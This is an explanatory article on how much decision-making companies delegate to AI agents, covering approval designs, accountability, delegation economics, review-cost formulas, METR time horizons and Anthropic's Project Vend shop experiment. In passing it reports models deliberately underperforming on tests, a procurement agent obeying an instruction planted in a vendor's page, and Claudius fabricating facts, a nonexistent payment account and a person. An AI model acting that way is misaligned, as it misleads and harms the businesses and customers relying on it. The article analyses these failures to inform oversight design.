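# Letting AI agents choose the action in business, legal and professional work

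## What it means to let an AI agent choose the action

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. It might search a database, send an email, change a file or pay a bill. Many companies first used AI models to answer questions and draft text, and a person decided what to do with the result. An agent makes some of those decisions itself. *Action choice* is the power to decide which step to take next, rather than just carry out a step someone else has chosen.

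The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*. The *delegation problem* is how much choice a principal should give an agent that may know more or work faster, but may also make mistakes or pursue other goals. Economists have long studied a version of it, the principal–agent problem, in employees and contractors whose interests differ from those of the people who hire them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the idea to AI. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. They also warn about badly stated goals, which a system can meet literally without doing what the principal intended. An agent told to minimise overdue invoices could meet its target by paying bills that the company disputes.

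### One invoice, three designs

Suppose a company orders 40 chairs at $150 each. The warehouse rejects two as damaged, but the supplier's invoice is for the full $6,000. Before paying, an accounts department will usually do a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the purchase order (what the company ordered) and the goods receipt (what it accepted). In this case the invoice matches the purchase order but not the receipt, which shows 38 chairs. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes nearly the same situation. The agent must match six invoices line by line and post only those that match fully. While it is working, a correction for rejected units makes one of the invoices a mismatch.

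In a *fixed workflow*, people set the steps and their order in advance, even if an AI model performs some of them. A model might read the supplier's PDF. Ordinary software then runs the match, checks for duplicates and, if everything agrees, pays on the due date. The chair invoice fails the match, so it goes to a clerk, who finds out what went wrong and decides whether to ask for a corrected invoice, pay for 38 chairs and dispute the rest, or hold the whole sum until replacements arrive. Invoices that do match go through without anyone looking at them, but whoever wrote the rule, not the software, chose to pay them all.

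The second design gives an agent the goal of settling the invoice correctly and requires *prior approval*, meaning a person must agree to an action before the agent takes it. The agent can read the company's records freely. It finds the warehouse's rejection note, checks the contract, and proposes asking the supplier for a $300 credit and then paying $5,700. The clerk still approves or rejects each step, but the agent now investigates and so selects which options the clerk sees. If the agent doesn't mention waiting for replacement chairs, the clerk may not think of that option.

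In the third design the agent has a *scope of authority*, a set of actions it may take without asking. The company might let it write to suppliers about discrepancies and pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 for goods the warehouse has accepted. The agent then obtains the credit and sends the $5,700 by itself. It must propose larger payments to the clerk, and it may never accept new bank details for a supplier. The company relies on *review by sampling*, in which a person checks a share of the agent's actions afterward, say one payment in twenty.

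| Decision | Fixed workflow | Agent with prior approval | Agent with a scope of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records to check, and in what order | Process designer, in advance | Agent | Agent |
| What to do about the rejected chairs | Clerk | Agent proposes, clerk decides | Agent |
| Whether to release the $5,700 | Clerk | Clerk | Agent |
| Whether to pay early for a discount | Process designer, in advance | Agent proposes, clerk decides | Agent |
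| Whether to accept new bank details | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Where the limits lie | Manager | Manager | Manager |

Real systems mix these designs. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) splits the work of paying suppliers into separate jobs, including validating invoices, detecting duplicates, proposing payments and executing them. A company could fully automate the first two and let the software propose payments but not execute them. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, suggest sorting an agent's possible actions into three tiers before building it: those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. Because letting an agent keep trying is also a decision, they would have the designers write down when it must give up, for instance after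 a number of failed attempts or at a deadline.

Prior approval can prevent a mistake, while sampling finds it afterwards, which helps only if someone can still correct it. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo without unreasonable expense or effort. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database, executing a financial trade and sending an external email as examples, and contrast them with drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Whether paying an invoice is reversible can depend on the recipient, since an honest supplier will return an overpayment but a fraudster won't.

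### Who acted, who answers and who pays

Suppose an AI agent pays a forged invoice. The agent performed the act, but *accountability*, the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an act and bear the consequences, might lie with the finance director who let the agent make payments. The loss falls first on the company, which may recover some of it from an insurer, a bank or the software's vendor, depending on its contracts and the law. Companies already divide these roles when people do the work. A clerk enters the payment, a manager explains it to the auditors, and the company bears the loss. An agent replaces only the clerk, so people and organisations still have to answer for the payment and bear the loss.

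Sources differ on whether accountability can be transferred. Tomašev and colleagues include a transfer of accountability in their definition of intelligent delegation. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil say it stays with the organisation that delegates, even when the agent runs without supervision. Singapore's government took a similar position in January 2026, when its digital ministry, MDDI, emphasised in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that humans are ultimately accountable. The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*.

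Much of the difference comes from who receives the task. Tomašev and colleagues write about delegation to both people and software. A person can explain a decision, lose a job over it or pay damages, but an AI agent has no job or money to lose, so a company that names its agent as the accountable party has in effect made no one accountable. The law also requires a particular person to perform some acts, such as signing a court filing.

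### Autonomy is separate from capability

Capability is how well an agent performs a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

To show that the level is a design decision, they keep the model, its tools and the request the same and change only the user's role. In each case, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and opens the sources, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan and keeps some tasks, such as analysing the data. As a consultant, the user comments on the work and can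 pause it, but can't take it over. An approver is involved only at high-stakes moments, and an observer mostly watches but has an emergency stop.

An agent can have a great deal of autonomy even if it can do very little. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background with no supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. A strong model that must consult its user before every action can do much more but has little autonomy.

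ExxonMobil approves AI systems in two steps, according to Zheng and colleagues. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets the upper limit on what it may do. They then decide what it may do, based on the risk, whether people can reverse its actions, and how much accountability the company is willing to take on. One of the company's systems finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and launches a repair job. It could run the whole sequence from a request to "find and fix data gaps", but a human supervisor still approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems depend on.

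Another system helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can carry out multi-step tasks, but the company limits it to giving advice. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the levels where people carry out the actions themselves or supervise them. The two cases show that a company can set capability and permission separately. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the scheme to future work, so it is not yet clear whether the companies set them well.

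Users can also change what they permit an agent to do without much change in the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when its default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew steadily across model releases, without a jump at each launch. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. The company sells the product and was interpreting its own data, but the steady growth does suggest that something besides capability contributed.

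Six months later the company changed the default for most individual and team plans from approval by a person to approval by software. An automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Goals and limits in place of steps

Business process management is the discipline of organising the activities an organisation uses to reach its goals. Traditionally it produces written procedures and flow charts, which software can follow. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) reproduces a short procedure for staff purchases: confirm that the expense is under $250, ask the manager of the purchasing department for approval, then go on to the purchase order. The procedure does not cover expenses of $250 or more.

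*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation, the execution of predefined tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy inside a *frame*, a set of rules and restrictions within which the agent works out its own steps. In one of its examples, an agent must reject student assignments handed in late. The traditional specification lists the steps that follow a rejection: retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database, and email the student. A frame could replace this list with one prohibition, that the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then send the email before or after recording the student's details.

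For the chairs, a frame might require the agent to settle valid invoices by their due date, never pay for goods the warehouse hasn't accepted, and never pay the same invoice twice. These rules would cover the damaged chairs, a part delivery and many other problems that would each need their own branch on a flow chart. But Arora and colleagues would rule out an agent wherever a fixed workflow already performs adequately, which probably includes a plain three-way match. Invoices that fail the match are better candidates, if the time saved outweighs the agent's errors.

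Limits also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. Its written procedure treated anything under $50,000 as standard, but company policy had since changed to require procurement review above $25,000. The supplier's record carried a flag for that review, and the purchase order showed procurement's approval as still pending. The procedure didn't tell the agent to check the flag. The agent kept to its written limit, passed over both signals and treated the order as matched.

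How a company enforces a limit also matters. Calvanese and colleagues mention purchasing systems in which staff can create and pay orders only through central software that enforces a "four-eyes" rule, meaning a second person must approve. An agent connected to such a system can't pay alone, whatever it chooses. If the same rule is written only in the agent's instructions, it depends on the agent following them. Calvanese and colleagues list writing frames and making sure agents comply with them during operation among the field's open research problems.

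They also admit that practitioners may call any tool with a language model inside it an agent. Researchers also differ on what counts as an agent, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes systems that merely execute predefined workflows. A buyer can therefore learn little about who will choose the actions from seeing a product labeled an agent.

### How widely companies use agents

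Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports on McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Official statistics suggest lower adoption across the economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% after weighting firms by employment.

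The accounting and consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, and 41% said their organisations already let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

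## When delegation pays: weighing time saved against the cost of errors

A company that lets an agent act alone saves the time a person would have spent doing or approving the task, but it accepts some mistakes that a person would have prevented. Economists first studied this tradeoff by asking how much freedom a boss should give a subordinate who knows more than the boss does.

### Limiting the choices

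Bengt Holmström developed the basic model of delegation between 1977 and 1984, in works including *On The Theory of Delegation*. In this model, a principal doesn't know the facts on which the right decision depends. The agent does, but wants something slightly different. The principal names a set of permitted actions and lets the agent pick one, rather than using pay to correct the difference. The economist Andreas Kleiner describes the trade-off between giving the agent discretion to use its information and restricting its choices to counter its bias.

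Suppose a repair could cost any amount up to $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only the maintenance manager knows how much it needs. The manager always wants to spend $10,000 more than necessary. A fixed budget would make no use of the manager's knowledge, and a manager with complete freedom would overspend by $10,000 every time. If the owner's loss grows with the square of the over- or underspend, the best rule is to let the manager spend anything up to $90,000. This cap affects only repairs that need more than $80,000, and it is too high for about half of those and too low for the rest. A manager who wanted to overspend by $30,000 should get a cap of $70,000, and one who wanted to spend only what the repair needed would not need a cap.

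Economists call this pattern the Ally Principle: the closer the agent's aims are to the principal's, the more discretion the agent should have. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the principle can fail for small changes in bias when only a limited number of situations can arise. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that when agents must spend effort to learn the facts, the principal can do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. The best rule in that model also forbids decisions close to the one the agent would favour before doing any research, which gives the agent a reason to do some.

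### Formal and real authority

A boss can have the right to decide without having much control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right formal authority and the control real authority. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal can always overrule the agent, but if she has learned nothing, she accepts the agent's proposal because that is better than picking a project blindly.

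Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, the principal's expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is the profit from her best project, E is the probability that she learns the facts, and e is the probability that the agent does. The last term, α, is the share of B she can expect from the agent's favourite project. Take a busy manager with E = 0.2, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8. She chooses the project herself 20% of the time and approves the agent's choice 72% of the time. Together these give her about 78% of B. She has all the formal authority and most of the profit, but the agent makes most of the decisions.

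A clerk who must approve every payment an AI agent proposes can easily end up with only formal authority, while the agent in effect makes the decisions. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and an agent that works quickly can cause both. They also find that giving up formal authority has a benefit, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate.

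In 2020, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modeled a principal who gives a decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to study the options. When the principal needs the person's effort, she is more likely to let the person decide, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

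### What carries over to software

Most of this theory assumes only that the principal knows less than the agent and can't write complete instructions, and both conditions hold for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent may reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, each within the limit. A cap on each action, like the maintenance manager's, doesn't limit how many times the agent can repeat it.

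Darapaneni and colleagues identify three ways an AI agent can diverge from its principal even if it has no interests of its own. Its written goal may be incomplete, as with the instruction to minimise overdue invoices. It may act on information that the principal never saw and would have rejected, such as the vendor's page. And the principal may see only the results, not the steps.

A company can't punish or reward an AI agent as it would an employee, because the agent has no job or bonus to lose. That leaves monitoring the agent and restricting what it can do. The company can still put pressure on the vendor through the contract, though the vendor doesn't choose the agent's actions.

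The argument about initiative is also weaker for AI agents. A human subordinate may investigate more when nobody can overrule the result, but there is little reason to expect an AI agent to search harder because a company has removed the approval step. Ball and Gao's case for a biased agent likewise depends on research being a burden to the agent. The main reason to let software act without approval is therefore the time it saves.

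### How much to review

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for that saving. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviewing the remaining share, 1 − a. The second is the harm from the unreviewed share. It includes β, a measure of how far errors spread, because one unreviewed mistake can cause others. If the agent records a wrong price and nobody checks it, later orders will use that price.

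Raising *a* slightly saves *c* in review and adds h + 2βha in harm. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

The company should review everything if this value is below 0 and nothing if it is above 1. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when *h* is smaller.

The book's figures use β = 1.5. When the expected harm is 0.3 of the cost of a review, the best unreviewed share is 0.78, so a person should check a little over a fifth of the actions. The text describes this ratio as a third, but exactly one third would give 0.67. At a ratio of 0.8, the best share drops to 0.08. By Darapaneni and colleagues' own formula, full autonomy is worthwhile at β = 1.5 if the expected harm is at most a quarter of the review cost, although they write that it isn't worthwhile when errors spread.

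A company that misses the best mix of reviewed and unreviewed actions may lose a little money or a lot. Suppose a review costs $1. If the expected harm is 30 cents, the best mix costs 73 cents per action and reviewing nothing costs 75 cents, so a company would hardly notice the difference. If the expected harm is 80 cents, the best mix costs 99 cents and reviewing nothing costs $2. A company unsure which case applies has good reason to start by reviewing everything, since that costs $1 in both.

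This is a conceptual model, and Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated its parameters. It treats every action an agent takes as equally risky, although a company would normally set a different level of review for each kind of action. It also assumes that review catches every error.

### When reviewers miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the errors, each reviewed action still carries harm of (1 − d)h. Assuming the missed errors don't spread, the best unreviewed share becomes (c − dh) / (2βh). With β = 1.5 and a harm ratio of 0.8, this share rises from 0.08 when reviewers catch every error to 0.25 when they catch half. The company should review less because each review prevents less harm, not because autonomy has become safer. Its total cost per action also rises by about a third.

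For a single action the sum is simpler. Suppose the agent makes an error with probability *p*, and an error costs *L*. Without review the expected loss is pL. With review it is c + (1 − d)pL, the cost of the check plus the errors the reviewer misses. Review therefore pays when

dpL > c

The company can also have a person do the whole task, but this takes the person's time, and the person can make mistakes. The figures below are invented and leave out the cost of running the agent.

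| | $120 invoice | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent makes an error (*p*) | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of an error (*L*) | $50 | $50,000 |
| Cost of review (*c*) | $2 | $600 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches (*d*) | 80% | 90% |
| Cost of a person's time to do the task | $6 | $3,000 |
| Chance the person makes an error | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Expected cost: agent alone** | **$1.00** | **$2,500** |
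| **Expected cost: agent with review** | **$2.20** | **$850** |
| **Expected cost: person does the task** | **$6.50** | **$3,100** |

An error on the invoice costs less than the invoice itself because most suppliers refund overpayments. Checking the invoice would cost $2 and prevent 80 cents of expected loss, so the company should let the agent pay. The check would be justified only if an error cost more than $125.

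The error in the filing is a *hallucination*, false content that an AI model presents as fact, in this case a court decision that doesn't exist. The $50,000 covers sanctions, redoing the work and losing the client. Looking up every citation takes two hours and costs $600, and it prevents $2,250 of expected loss. A lawyer's 15-minute skim of the draft, which costs $75 and catches only a fifth of the errors, also passes the test because it prevents $500 of expected loss. But the skim and the remaining expected loss total $2,075, more than twice the total with a full check. The test only compares a particular review with no review, so the company still has to compare different kinds of review.

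Having a lawyer write the filing from scratch becomes the cheapest option once an error costs more than $800,000, because the few mistakes the reviewer misses then cost more than the hours the agent saves. Tomašev and colleagues do no such calculation, but they similarly conclude that the cost of rigorous monitoring may make a person the cheaper choice for high-consequence tasks.

These sums treat each error as a separate event. If the agent misreads one supplier's price list, it might make the same mistake on the next 40 invoices, turning a $50 loss into $2,000. Checking a sample of payments works well against repeated errors like this. A clerk who checks one payment in twenty, and spots 80% of the errors in those, has about an 80% chance of catching the misreading at least once in the 40 invoices, compared with a 4% chance of catching an error that happens only once.

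Errors also build up when agents pass work to each other. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the principal intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten loses about 26%.

### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy can accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers. Their first argument is about speed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete successfully. An agent that finishes in ten minutes and then waits a day for approval loses most of that advantage. The cost of review should therefore include the cost of the delay as well as the reviewer's wages. If waiting for approval makes the company miss a 2% discount on a $5,700 invoice, the delay adds $114 to the cost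 of the review.

Reviewers are also scarce. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) discusses a study of more than 100,000 software developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Autonomous coding agents led developers to save 180% more code changes, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Bhati's explanation is that review, testing and other later stages can't keep up. If a team can review 200 changes a day and its agents produce 1,000, at least 80% will either wait or go out unreviewed, whatever result the formula gives.

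That shows a bottleneck, but removing the reviewers might not be the right way to fix it. In another study that Bhati cites, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the changes users saved, so people were filtering out more than half of it. Bhati recommends matching the amount of review to the risk, with little review for a documentation change and several independent checks for a dangerous one. This frees up reviewers without treating every change as safe. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too much, and note that the answer depends on the task.

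Falling error rates are a stronger argument for reviewing less. Each improvement lowers *p*, and at some point review is no longer worthwhile. In the filing example, that happens when the chance of an error falls from 5% to about 1.3%. Companies that haven't revisited their approval rules in a year may well be checking too much. However, a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking carefully, so *d* can fall along with *p*. An agent's average error rate can also fall while it remains poor at a particular kind of task.

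People make mistakes too, so an agent's error rate should be compared with theirs. It would be unfair to reject an agent for erring on 2% of invoices if the clerk errs on 3%. A company can't make this comparison if it has never measured its clerks' errors. But equal error rates don't mean equal losses. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, while an agent may repeat the error on every order that page influences. The agent therefore needs a lower error rate than the clerk, or something that stops it before the error spreads.

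Together, these arguments are a good case for letting agents take low-stakes, reversible actions alone, but for a court filing they mostly support better and faster review.

### What success half the time is worth

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how an AI agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can safely run unattended.

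This figure doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot for METR with tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

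An agent that succeeds half the time is valuable if its failures do little harm and are easy to detect. A programmer can run an automatic test on the agent's code, throw away what fails and ask again. But repeated attempts won't complete every task. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third. The result varied between attempts only on the rest.

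In the filing example, an error rate of 50% would bring the expected cost of an unreviewed filing to $25,000. Even if a lawyer reviewed the filing and caught 90% of the errors, the total would be $3,100, the same as having the lawyer write it, not counting the time spent redoing failed filings.

Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The next month it corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Extending a curve through the two February estimates to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about nine seconds.

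The nine-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so the simple curve is unreliable for short tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. But a law firm can't use a 50% or 80% horizon to determine whether an agent will get 99.9% of its citations right.

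The tasks also differ from office work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use (operating software through the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The November tests included some work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

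Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure, which were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, but a company deciding what to delegate could easily extrapolate in the same way. It would learn more from counting errors on a few hundred of its own invoices.

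### Rules for drawing the line

Companies can't repeat this calculation before every action, so researchers have proposed rules that let them do part of it in advance. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Three of them correspond closely to terms in the formula. Criticality, the severity of a failure, raises *L*, while reversibility lowers it. Verifiability, how easily someone can check the result, determines both *c* and *d*. Tomašev and colleagues want oversight to change with the task and the circumstances, which a fixed list of approvals doesn't allow.

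*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, a set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent is sufficiently confident that it has understood the request, is relying on acceptable evidence, is following a permitted method, and has the authority to act. The required confidence rises with the severity of the action.

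In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an employee's meeting moves and an agent must rebook the trip. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it may hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It must refer international trips to a person. Armesto and Kolb also point out that two permitted steps can be forbidden in combination. A company might let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not approve a payment they drafted.

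They leave the thresholds open, but the review formula offers one way to set them. If *P* is the probability that an action is right, the agent should act alone when *P* is at least 1 − c/(dL). With the earlier figures, the threshold is 95% for the invoice, which the agent meets with its actual 98%, and 98.7% for the filing, which it misses at 95%. The weak point is the agent's estimate of its own confidence. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so a company would have to test those estimates against results.

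Arora and colleagues start earlier, with whether a task should have an agent at all. A good candidate meets most of six conditions:

- Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance.
- The work requires interpreting unstructured material, such as letters or notes.
- It involves acting in several systems.
- Someone can tell whether it is going well before harm occurs.
- The team can limit the harm.
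- The team has set a measurable target that would justify the extra complexity.

They apply the six criteria to two proposed agents. The first would coordinate hospital discharges, which is the riskier task but has more need of an agent, and it meets all six. Its target is to cut discharge delays and the rate of errors in matching medication lists by at least 20% over 90 patients. The second would comment on programmers' code. It fails four of the criteria because the steps are predictable, the material is structured, the agent would need to read only one system, and the likely gain is small. A language model with a good prompt would be enough for that task.

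Arora and colleagues also list conditions that rule out an agent no matter how many of the six it meets. One is that the agent's actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Read strictly, this condition would also rule out the discharge agent, since a medication error can injure a patient. They avoid this by forbidding the agent to sign discharge orders or change medication orders, and by having a clinician approve the discharge. The condition makes more sense if it applies to single actions instead of whole tasks.

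In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026), the information systems researcher Jonny Holmström describes three tiers of approval for an agent that answers customers' billing questions. In the first, the agent drafts a reply and a person sends it. In the second, it sends standard replies itself, but only if the records match and nothing unusual appears, such as a sign of fraud or financial hardship. In the third, it closes a narrow class of routine cases without approval, while people monitor the results. The agent can never waive a charge.

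Jonny Holmström treats each move up a tier as a new decision that needs its own evidence, because success at one tier is a poor predictor of success at the next. An agent that explains invoices well might handle a hardship claim badly. A change of model or billing policy should also prompt a new review of what the agent is allowed to do.

The three proposals fit together reasonably well. A company could use the six conditions to choose tasks, the tiers to sort actions, and the confidence thresholds within the second tier. But none has much evidence supporting it yet. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework, and Arora and colleagues say that testing theirs on real systems is the next step.

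### Costs that fall on other people

An expected cost is an average, and a company may go out of business before its losses average out. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a small firm can absorb only the $1,000 loss. That firm would be sensible to pay for more review than the expected cost alone would justify.

The law also removes the choice of whether to review some actions. Darapaneni and colleagues say every such action must be reviewed, whatever the cost. Their examples include decisions with legal effect on a person under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

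The formula also counts only losses to whoever does the calculation. Economists call a harm to someone outside an arrangement an externality. The rival vendor that the procurement agent wrongly ignored lost sales, though it had never agreed to let an AI choose. Darapaneni and colleagues note that such harms are hard to trace, because the vendor's page, the model, the permissions and the infrequent reviews all contributed. They add that some actions benefit outsiders, and a full account would include those benefits too.

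Counting the costs to people outside the company can change whether review is worthwhile. In the invoice example, an error costs the company $50, and review is worth its cost only if an error costs more than $125. Suppose the error is a missed payment, and the supplier also loses $100 in overdraft fees. The total cost is then $150, so review is worthwhile overall, but the company still saves money by skipping it unless a contract or a court makes it pay the supplier's $100.

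## Project Vend: an AI agent running a small shop

Running a snack shop involves many decisions like the one about the $120 invoice, where a mistake costs little and someone can usually fix it. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic put an agent built on its model Claude in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems.

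### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which covers the first phase, describes an agent nicknamed Claudius that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. Its instructions told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic published these instructions but left out the starting balance.

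Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, send emails and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius could therefore reach real suppliers only through people, but it could set prices and grant discounts on its own.

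The shop lost money. Anthropic shows the loss only in a chart, where the steepest drop comes from a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius priced below what it had paid. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items.

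### What went wrong, and why

The demand for metal cubes began when one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The immediate cause of the mispricing was missing information, but weak judgement contributed, because Claudius had a search tool and didn't use it. Its wide scope of authority also contributed, because it could sell at any price.

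Better information would not prevent every error of this kind, because some are obvious without it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent at one of the company's office machines that declared a "happy hour" with everything at $1, then agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price.

The discounts were mainly a failure of judgement. Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed with the criticism and said it would abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant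 requests. Narrower authority would have limited the damage, since software can refuse any price below cost, however persuasive the customer is.

Claudius also invented facts. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Limiting the agent's authority seems the easiest fix here, because ordinary software could insert the payment details. Andon Labs attributes many of its agents' false statements to missing information, either because the correct fact has dropped out of the context window or because the agent didn't check. But this doesn't explain every case. A GPT-5 agent claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when an Andon Labs employee challenged it, it supplied the tool's name and a list of inputs.

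On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day, and explained the episode as a joke someone had played on it. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion.

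Other mistakes were failures to act. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six-pack sells online for $15, but Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. Because no sale took place, anyone reviewing Claudius's sales, before or after they went through, would have missed this mistake.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, covers the second phase. The first and second phases had no clear boundary because the team kept changing the system as it ran.

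| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Duration | About a month | Several months |
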